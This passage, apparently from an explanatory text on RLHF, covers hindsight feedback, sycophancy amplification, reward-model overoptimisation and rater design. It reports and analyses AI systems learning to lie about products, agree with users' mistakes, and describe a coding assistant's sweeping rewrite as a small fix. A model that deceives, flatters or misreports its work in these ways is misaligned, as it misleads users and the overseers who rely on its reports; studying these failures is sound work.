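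Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. Only the chatbot has the full specifications. They score the result as −1 if the customer buys something unsuitable and 0 if the customer buys nothing. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

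If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest television has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, worth 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the customer prefers the false answer 69% of the time. Once the television has arrived, the false answer is worth −1, and the customer prefers it only 27% of the time. The chatbot could change the customer's expectations but not the television's resolution. It also can't change a simulated outcome, as long as the simulator doesn't base that outcome on the chatbot's claims.

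A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the outcomes during training. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course). When the evaluator judged the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the advice fell, but both rose when the evaluator judged after seeing the simulated outcomes.

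Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. Each person was given a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose whether to buy. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the regret rate was the share who did.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True value of the choice | Regret rate |
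|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants were almost tied on immediate ratings, so a company A/B testing satisfaction at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

Real people took part only in the test. Both assistants had learned from a simulated evaluator, including the one that the paper describes as trained with RLHF. The shopping task also has an unusually clear outcome, since the television either meets the requirement or doesn't. The consequences of taking advice about a marriage are much harder to simulate. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of buying a suitable television would not have received a lower second rating for it.

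Measuring real consequences avoids the errors of simulating them but takes longer. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from individual replies than heart reactions. Whether a person returns a month later depends on hundreds of replies and on much else in their life. The finding suggests that OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction will be difficult to carry out.

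### Monitoring, selecting data and direct reward

The best-supported use of user reactions is monitoring a product. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot with P[Love] and compared the scores with the change in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. None of these versions had trained directly on hearts, so the result doesn't show that the scores would still predict hearts after such training. The researchers recommend using P[Love] to block bad releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures a positive tone.

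Complaints deserve more attention than praise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. AI judges are poor at finding such cases on their own. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict whether users had been satisfied with a reply. The most accurate model recognised 89.1% of the good experiences but only 61.5% of the bad ones. A model trained on real users' reactions recognised 72.4% of the bad ones, but it missed more of the good ones.

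Reactions are also useful for selecting data. Developers can use repeated requests and angry replies to choose which conversations most need review by paid raters, and a rater who checks the facts can overrule a user who wanted flattery. Using predicted reactions to pick the replies a model will imitate is riskier, and Nie and colleagues' experience supports it only as a minor addition to annotators' judgments.

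The case for using user reactions directly as reward is narrow. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. Cursor's use of surviving edits nearly meets the first condition, but its engineers still had to keep repairing the reward. A thumbs-up for emotional or medical advice usually does not meet it. In the invoicing job, the maintainer's same-day reaction mostly reflects the assistant's report. A better reward would be based on whether customers received the right due date in the next 31-day month, though it would still not account for the eleven rewritten files.

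## What happens when training pushes hard on learned scores?

Suppose the maintainer tells the coding assistant that the wrong due dates come from the tax module. She is mistaken, and the assistant can either agree with her or correct her. Before preference training, it agrees 30% of the time. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, 62% choose the one that agrees. After training on this mild preference, the assistant could agree 41% of the time, 75% of the time or nearly always, depending on how hard training pushes on the scores.

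### How a mild bias grows

The Bradley–Terry model turns a 62–38 vote into a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.49/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the multiplier is 1.63 and agreement rises from 30% to 41%. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is 7.1 and agreement rises to 75%, even though the raters' bias is the same.

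Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be any measurable feature of a response, such as 1 if it agrees with a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. With β again as the weight on the KL penalty, training changes the average value of g by:

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both calculated over the starting model's responses. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a feature becomes more common exactly when responses with it tend to get larger weights, exp(r/β). In the example with β = 0.25, agreeing answers have a weight of 7.1 and corrections have a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.1 − 1), or 1.28, and the average weight is 2.83. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.45, so agreement rises by 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%.

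A model that rarely agrees with mistakes before training will also agree with them less often afterward. If the assistant had started out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to about 7%.

Average scores don't reliably predict what happens under strong training pressure. Suppose every correction scores 1, while one in ten agreeing answers scores 2 and the rest score 0. Corrections score much higher on average, so a developer who compared only the averages would think this reward model safe. Training at β = 1 does lower agreement, from 30% to 21%. But under the stronger pressure of β = 0.25, the few high-scoring agreeing answers dominate and agreement rises to 70%.

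### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection applies similar pressure without changing the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the maintainer gets a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If each answer has a 70% chance of being a correction, all four out of four are corrections 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and she gets agreement the other 76%.

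The size of the score gap makes no difference here, because the selection depends only on the ranking. A 51% preference that the reward model had learned perfectly would have the same effect as a 62% preference:

| Raters who prefer agreement | Agreement at β = 1 | At β = 0.25 | At β = 0.1 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 31% | 33% | 39% | 76% |
| 56% | 35% | 53% | 83% | 76% |
| 62% | 41% | 75% | 98% | 76% |

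The 56% row is close to the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. All the figures assume that every agreeing answer gets one score and every correction gets another. When scores vary within each group, the two groups overlap, and a small gap between their average scores has less effect on best-of-N.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a covariance result for best-of-N. Each response's weight is its percentile among the starting model's scores, raised to the power N − 1. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.73, and one at the median has 0.13.

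### Measuring the bias in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. The researchers scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

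They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from another language model. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and rarer on the rest. That model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after PPO training than before it.

The measurement has some flaws. The language model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, so the score gaps may partly reflect the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers. A few prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Still, the gaps correctly predicted the direction of change in a separate set of answers.

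Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may choose the answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this. If it is true, ratings from ordinary users would be riskier than ratings from contractors.

### Taking points off for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

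λ = β · ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the 62% example, λ is 0.25 × ln 7.1, or 0.49, which cancels the score gap and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with a few high-scoring agreeable answers, λ is zero at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.25. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalised policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

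The penalty does nothing about the 30% of cases in which the assistant already agreed with the maintainer's mistake. It also requires a program that can recognise when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. People often imply their views without stating them, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the program misses, such as selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-N less sycophantic.

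### When scores rise and quality falls

In the tax module example, the reward model learned the raters' preference exactly. Real reward models also make their own errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. Overoptimisation is training against a learned score past the point where higher scores mean better behaviour. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

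When a score contains random error, the answers it ranks highest are, on average, worse than their scores suggest. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. But selecting harder for high scores doesn't lower average quality under this kind of error, because higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a more systematic way about the answers it scores highest, which could happen if the policy now produces kinds of text that no rater compared.

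*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human judgments, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to judge the results.

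The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the learned score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was approximately:

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constant a governs the early improvement and b the later decline. According to these formulas, best-of-N loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

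Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The KL divergence of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 10 even when N is 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

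DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Adding a correction for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

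### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

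The argument treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random sample. The best of 1,000 normally distributed draws is only slightly better than the best of 500, so each doubling of the data adds less than the one before. The formula also suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit than this wastes data, and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

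Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the rule that concerns data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured the peak gold score under best-of-N, with N up to 8,192. The square root of ln M explained 95–99% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 72–80% for the square root of M in the tests without label noise. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, since plain ln M fitted almost as well.

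In its simplest form, the rule implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the possible gain by only about 40%. The experiments involved no human raters and no policy training. In one test, random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and the pattern persisted with a slightly looser fit.

More comparisons don't remove a bias that raters share. In the tax module example, a million more votes from similar people would only make the estimate of the 0.49 gap more precise.

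### Stronger penalties and early stopping

A stronger KL penalty limits both the damage and the benefit. Raising β from 0.25 to 1 limits agreement with the maintainer's mistake to 41% instead of 75%. If the same share of raters preferred clear explanations to muddled ones, the higher β would limit the improvement in clarity by just as much.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. A stronger penalty made training settle sooner, but policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

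Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked, but outside a simulation there is no gold judge to measure it. The most direct substitute is to have people rate the current policy at intervals. Nie and colleagues treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, which takes less effort but is cruder.

Another check uses a second reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure it. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models were built from language models trained on the same text, so they probably shared some errors that the comparison could not reveal.

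### Combining several reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much such reward models have in common. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training text, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, the others scored that answer lower than it did, especially those built on a different language model. Given 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models picked different answers as the best more than half the time.

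An ensemble uses this disagreement by combining the scores of several reward models. Suppose an off-topic answer gets a score of 2 from one reward model and −1 from each of four others. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to produce such answers. The average score is −0.4, the median is −1, and the average minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement, is −1.6. (To remove the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, Eisenstein and colleagues first trained the models to keep the scores in each pair close to a total of zero.)

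Ensembles of five reward models did better than single ones, and ensembles built on five different language models did best. But no way of combining scores helps when all five models make the same mistake. For example, summaries were too short when the summariser was trained for factual accuracy and too long when it was trained for overall quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. If all five reward models had learned from the raters who blamed the tax module, they would all give higher scores to agreement.

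Ensembles of separate language models also take a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as a single network with several scoring layers, or one reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. Because these designs share more parameters, they are probably also more likely to share errors.

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to prevent extreme scores within a single reward model. Raters mark generated videos as pass or fail, and the reward model learns to score passes above fails. It also learns to give passing videos similar scores, so that a few don't score far above the rest. The researchers report better results from training video generators this way, but they also changed how they collect labels and how the reward model works.

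### Fresh comparisons

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about text unlike its training data, so one remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold judge chose the better one, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new policy.

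In the first round, strong optimisation drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive under similarly strong optimisation, though some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement had come by the third round. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training it on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first round, which had used the same number, so both fresh comparisons and a larger dataset helped.

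Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of the reward models from each round. This did better than using the newest reward model alone only when the reward models were larger.

The starting policy also mattered. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A developer who keeps updating one model, as Cursor does, may therefore have to return to an earlier version after a bad round instead of relying on better data to repair the current one.

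Fresh comparisons have the strongest results of these remedies, but the evidence comes from very small models (a policy with 410 million parameters and main reward models with 70 million). The simulated judge also missed nothing by definition, but human judges can miss things. People who can't see which files an assistant changed would make the same mistake when judging its latest work as they did with its earlier work.

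### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Training a policy to test a reward model is expensive, so developers often rely on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on these. The prompts cover topics including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". One set of questions has several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that a reward model doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

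The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per question in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark, reports a similar pattern for programming and mathematics.

A reward model's benchmark score is a much poorer guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO. The only reward models that did clearly worse were those with low scores and those that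 were a poor match for the policy.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced poor policies because they came from a different line of models than the policy. These included some that descended from the same version of Llama as the policy but had gone through different later training. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model.

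The original RewardBench had a similar weakness. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the reward models with the best scores on this benchmark tended to produce worse policies than models that scored slightly lower.

Part of the explanation may be that best-of-N depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while training also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores the better answer only 0.01 higher, best-of-N will always pick that answer, but training with β = 0.25 will raise its odds against the other by just 4%. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects how well it trains a policy.

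A benchmark also tests reward models on a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on test data, but their scores differed more as training changed the policy's answers. A benchmark can help a developer reject a bad reward model, but to choose between two good ones, the developer still has to train a policy with each and have people judge the results.

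## How should raters be chosen, instructed and checked?

Suppose the company behind the coding assistant wants to collect 12,000 new comparisons of repairs like A and B from people who can read code. It has a budget of $500,000, so it can spend about $42 on each comparison. The company has to find these people, tell them what makes one repair better than another, design the interface they use, and notice when their work is poor.

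### Six weeks of deliveries

Companies often buy judgments from a data vendor, which recruits and manages the raters. According to Lambert, vendors don't have enough staff to meet demand, so they favour famous customers and those with large budgets. Buyers have to book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead. Some vendors delivered the promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

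A contract of this size typically runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then use the early batches to find out where the instructions fail. Buyers discard more of the work in these batches than in later ones. If the company discards half of the first two weeks' work, the price of a usable comparison rises from $42 to $50.

Lambert says the data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. That requires a working training pipeline before the first delivery, since a buyer who can't train on the early batches can't tell the vendor what to change. Teams without a pipeline may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons of responses from a model they don't trust. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data is probably never used to train a final model.

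Skimping on the quality of feedback can also make a model worse. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a 2019 summariser that learned mainly to copy sentences from the source text. Researchers later attributed this to low-quality feedback.

### Choosing the raters

OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank several responses to a prompt, and write their own replies to delicate requests. Candidates also said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text. The researchers wanted at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. These cutoffs were not strict, and the final choice was subjective.

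Short tests of this kind are better at excluding careless people than at identifying good ones. If the pass mark is 75% agreement on 20 comparisons, someone guessing at random has only a 2% chance of passing, but a candidate whose long-run agreement is exactly 75% would fail 38% of the time.

There is also little sign that the screening made OpenAI's raters more consistent with one another. The contractors who supplied no training data skipped the screening test, yet they agreed with each other slightly more often than those who had passed it. The groups may have judged different material, and the test was partly meant to find people who were good at spotting sensitive content. (Whether raters should represent the public is a question for a later section.)

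### What the instructions decide

OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT raters in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that he recovered a copy and put it online. Under these instructions, raters judge whether a response is helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness includes answering the question the user meant to ask, without rambling. Truthfulness includes not misleading the user, so it would cover Assistant B's description of its work as a small fix.

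Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so the instructions include a rule for trade-offs. Raters should usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They should choose a less truthful or less harmless response only if it is much more helpful, the difference in truthfulness or harmlessness is slight, and the task is not high-stakes, as medical advice or a loan application would be. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

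However, this was the rule for the final evaluations. When Ouyang and colleagues collected the training data, they told raters to put helpfulness first. B's misleading report would have counted heavily against it in the evaluation, but a rater labelling training data could have ranked B first because its code was more useful. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones OpenAI used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed the change, but a company that buys an old dataset may not know which version of the instructions the raters followed.

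### Designing the screen

InstructGPT's raters first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7, then ranked the responses. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model, which makes a mild preference look stronger. Suppose 44 of a hundred raters choose repair A, 16 choose B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 73% of the votes and the gap in reward scores is about 1. If each tie counts as half a vote for each repair, A gets 64% and the gap falls to 0.58.

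A tie also differs from "I can't tell". A rater who has read both repairs and finds them equally good has provided evidence, unlike one who doesn't know the programming language. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change a lot when people can say they don't know. A separate "I can't tell" button lets the company send the pair to someone better qualified. InstructGPT's interface at least let raters skip a task.

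**Strength of preference.** A five-point scale can run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one side. Asking how much better a response is helps only if the developer uses the answer and doesn't reduce it to a win or a loss. NVIDIA used it and got a small gain.

Showing each model on a random side of the screen keeps careless clicks from favouring either one. Suppose raters click the left-hand response without reading in 10% of cases, and the company always shows its new model on the left. If the two models are equally good, the new one will win 55% of comparisons. Randomising the sides brings this back to 50%, though the careless clicks still add noise.

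Raters need enough time to find the faults the company cares about. People in experiments by Hosking and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues had little time and missed many errors, but neither team varied the time limit, so the results don't show how much extra time would help. The company could find out by giving raters twice the usual time on a random tenth of its comparisons and checking how many verdicts change.

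**One question or several.** InstructGPT's raters gave each response an overall score and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Specific questions preserve information that an overall score loses, but a rater's general impression can influence all the answers. Giving the questions to different people can limit this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and designing the procedure for each one separately. A programmer could judge whether B changed unrelated files, and someone who hasn't seen the code could judge whether B's report is clear.

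The person who wrote a request knows what it meant, but may also prefer an answer that confirms a mistake in it. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with raising the question of whether someone else should judge the responses, and lists it as unresolved. Using a separate judge is awkward in long conversations, because the writer can't continue until someone has chosen a reply. A reasonable compromise is to have the writer judge whether a response did what they wanted and a second person check its facts.

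### Teaching people to judge as the algorithm assumes

Most methods assume that people judge in a particular way. If that assumption is wrong, a developer can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Using the delivery-van game described earlier, they tried to get people to judge clips by either partial return (the points gained during the clip) or regret (how far the driving fell short of the best possible).

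In the first experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. A developer couldn't normally do this, because calculating the number requires the reward that training is supposed to discover. In the second experiment, they taught people to calculate the number and had them practise with feedback. In a variation, they taught people on the van game and tested them on a spaceship game with different rewards. In the last experiment, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

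| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Yes | Yes | Only for regret |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No | Yes, for both |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change | Yes, for both |

The results in the last column need caution because the researchers judged them by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test. They also conclude that all the training led to better rewards, although the partial-return group in the second experiment produced worse ones. They attribute the worse rewards to partial return itself, which can't distinguish some rewards that lead to very different driving.

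People who learned to calculate regret and then learned a new game reported more trouble concentrating than the partial-return group, and the learning seems to have exhausted them. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the van game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider a clip's points together with the prospects at its end, but the question significantly shifted judgments towards regret instead.

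One objection is that this kind of training changes the preference the developer is trying to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed how people turned their goals into choices, not the goals themselves. That is a good answer for the van game, where the researchers had taught everyone the same rewards and could check the result against them, but it is less convincing for chatbots, where nobody knows the rater's true reward. The wording of the question can then determine which quality the company measures. For example, if both repairs fix the due date, raters asked about immediate outcomes might call it a tie, while raters asked about decision-making would favour A.

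Choosing a clear question is a normal part of designing a survey, but training people until their answers fit a formula is harder to justify. In the spaceship experiment, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return, so it may be easier to use an algorithm that assumes regret than to train raters to follow partial return.

Raters may also change their answers if they know what the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted. The company should therefore tell raters whether to give their own reaction or their view of how the assistant ought to behave.

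### Working conditions and the rater's state

The best-known report on working conditions concerns safety labelling, not comparisons. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *TIME*, Perrigo (2023) described people in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text to help train a filter. They took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

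The 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's voluntary, anonymous survey were much happier. About 90% agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, though 32% found the work repetitive. Contractors who disliked the job may have been less likely to stay on the project or answer the survey.

Poor working conditions are bad for raters and may also affect their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress makes raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters work under similar strain, averaging their labels would not remove this preference.

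If a fraction f of judgments come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall preference for that reply rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47. That corresponds to a score gap of 0.12, and ideal training with β = 0.25 would make the comforting reply 62% likely instead of 50%.

Shared conditions would also make the average shift harder to estimate precisely, though they would not make it any larger. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

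All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, and their evidence about strain comes from other people's reports, mostly on content moderation and safety labelling. The rest of the paper proposes an audit that would give models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies validate the user. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of a public 8-billion-parameter model.

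The researchers acknowledge that even a clear result from that pilot would not show that stressed raters were the cause. A company with its own raters could test this more directly by randomly assigning some to judge distressing conversations before a set of ordinary ones, and others to judge the same ordinary set first. If the groups judge the ordinary conversations differently, the distressing material probably caused the difference. The study would need an ethical review and support for the raters.

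### Paying for careful answers

When a task has no answer key, companies commonly hide a few test questions among the ordinary work and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends test questions that have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the task. In its experiments, these revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which tell people to select a particular answer. The paper also finds that the benefit of checking more items grows more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters adjust their effort to the test.

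Hidden questions reward raters for agreeing with whoever wrote the answers. Coyne argues that this treats raters as extensions of the designers, with the raters applying the designers' opinions to new cases. That is fine if the company wants its own policy applied, but not if it wants to find out what programmers think. A and B would make a poor test question because 27 of the hundred raters honestly preferred B. A better question would compare a repair that fixes the due date with one that leaves it wrong. But this tests only whether raters are paying attention, and someone who passes may still judge harder cases poorly.

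Raters can also be checked against their own earlier answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes this, arguing that checking against an expert's preferences can take too many samples. Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert 75% of the time but repeats their own answers 90% of the time, while a careless rater who answers at random scores 50% on both. The careless rater is easier to spot on repeated items because the gap is 40 points rather than 25. However, a rater who always picks the left-hand response would also look perfectly consistent if the responses stayed in the same order.

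Peer-prediction payments use other raters' answers in place of an answer key. Simply paying people to agree is risky, because a rater who expects to be in the minority earns more by hiding it. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose a payment that uses three related comparisons. Suppose there is a third repair, C. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. Each answer, s, is +1 if the first repair named wins and −1 if it loses. Rater 1 receives:

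s₁ × s₂ − s₁ × s₃

Rater 1 therefore gains points for matching rater 2 and loses points for matching rater 3. If she prefers A to B, she has some reason to think that A is good and B is bad, so she might expect C to beat B 60% of the time and to beat A only 40% of the time. Then s₂ and s₃ would average 0.2 and −0.2, so she would earn an average of 0.4 points by reporting her preference for A. On average, she would lose 0.4 points by claiming to prefer B and earn nothing by tossing a coin.

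The payment stops rewarding honesty if she already knows her taste is unusual. Suppose she prefers B but knows that most people rank A first, C second and B last. She has the same expectations about the other two raters as before, so answering honestly loses 0.4 points and pretending to prefer A earns 0.4. The method assumes that all three repairs look alike in advance and that her own opinion is her only clue to what others will say.

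Raters could also earn more by agreeing to choose the longer response. If A is longer than B, and C is equally likely to be the longest, the middle or the shortest, rater 1 earns 2 points when C is in the middle and 0 otherwise. Rater 1 then averages 0.67 points, compared with 0.4 for honest reporting, because length is easier to agree on than quality. If all raters instead reported the opposite of what they thought, all the signs would flip and the payments would stay the same.

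In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to rankings. They pay two raters for each pair of items that both put in the same order. If one ranks the repairs A, C, B and the other A, B, C, they agree on two of the three pairs. Under the paper's assumptions, raters do best by answering honestly, even if they dislike risk. The paper also guarantees that honesty earns raters the most when they can all change strategy together, but this guarantee doesn't cover strategies that coordinate on outside labels for the items.

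Chen and colleagues tested the ranking payment on simulated data and a survey of sushi preferences. Tests of the earlier payment used the same sushi data and music-listening records. Neither experiment paid people to compare chatbot responses, so hidden questions with obvious answers are a safer choice for now.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

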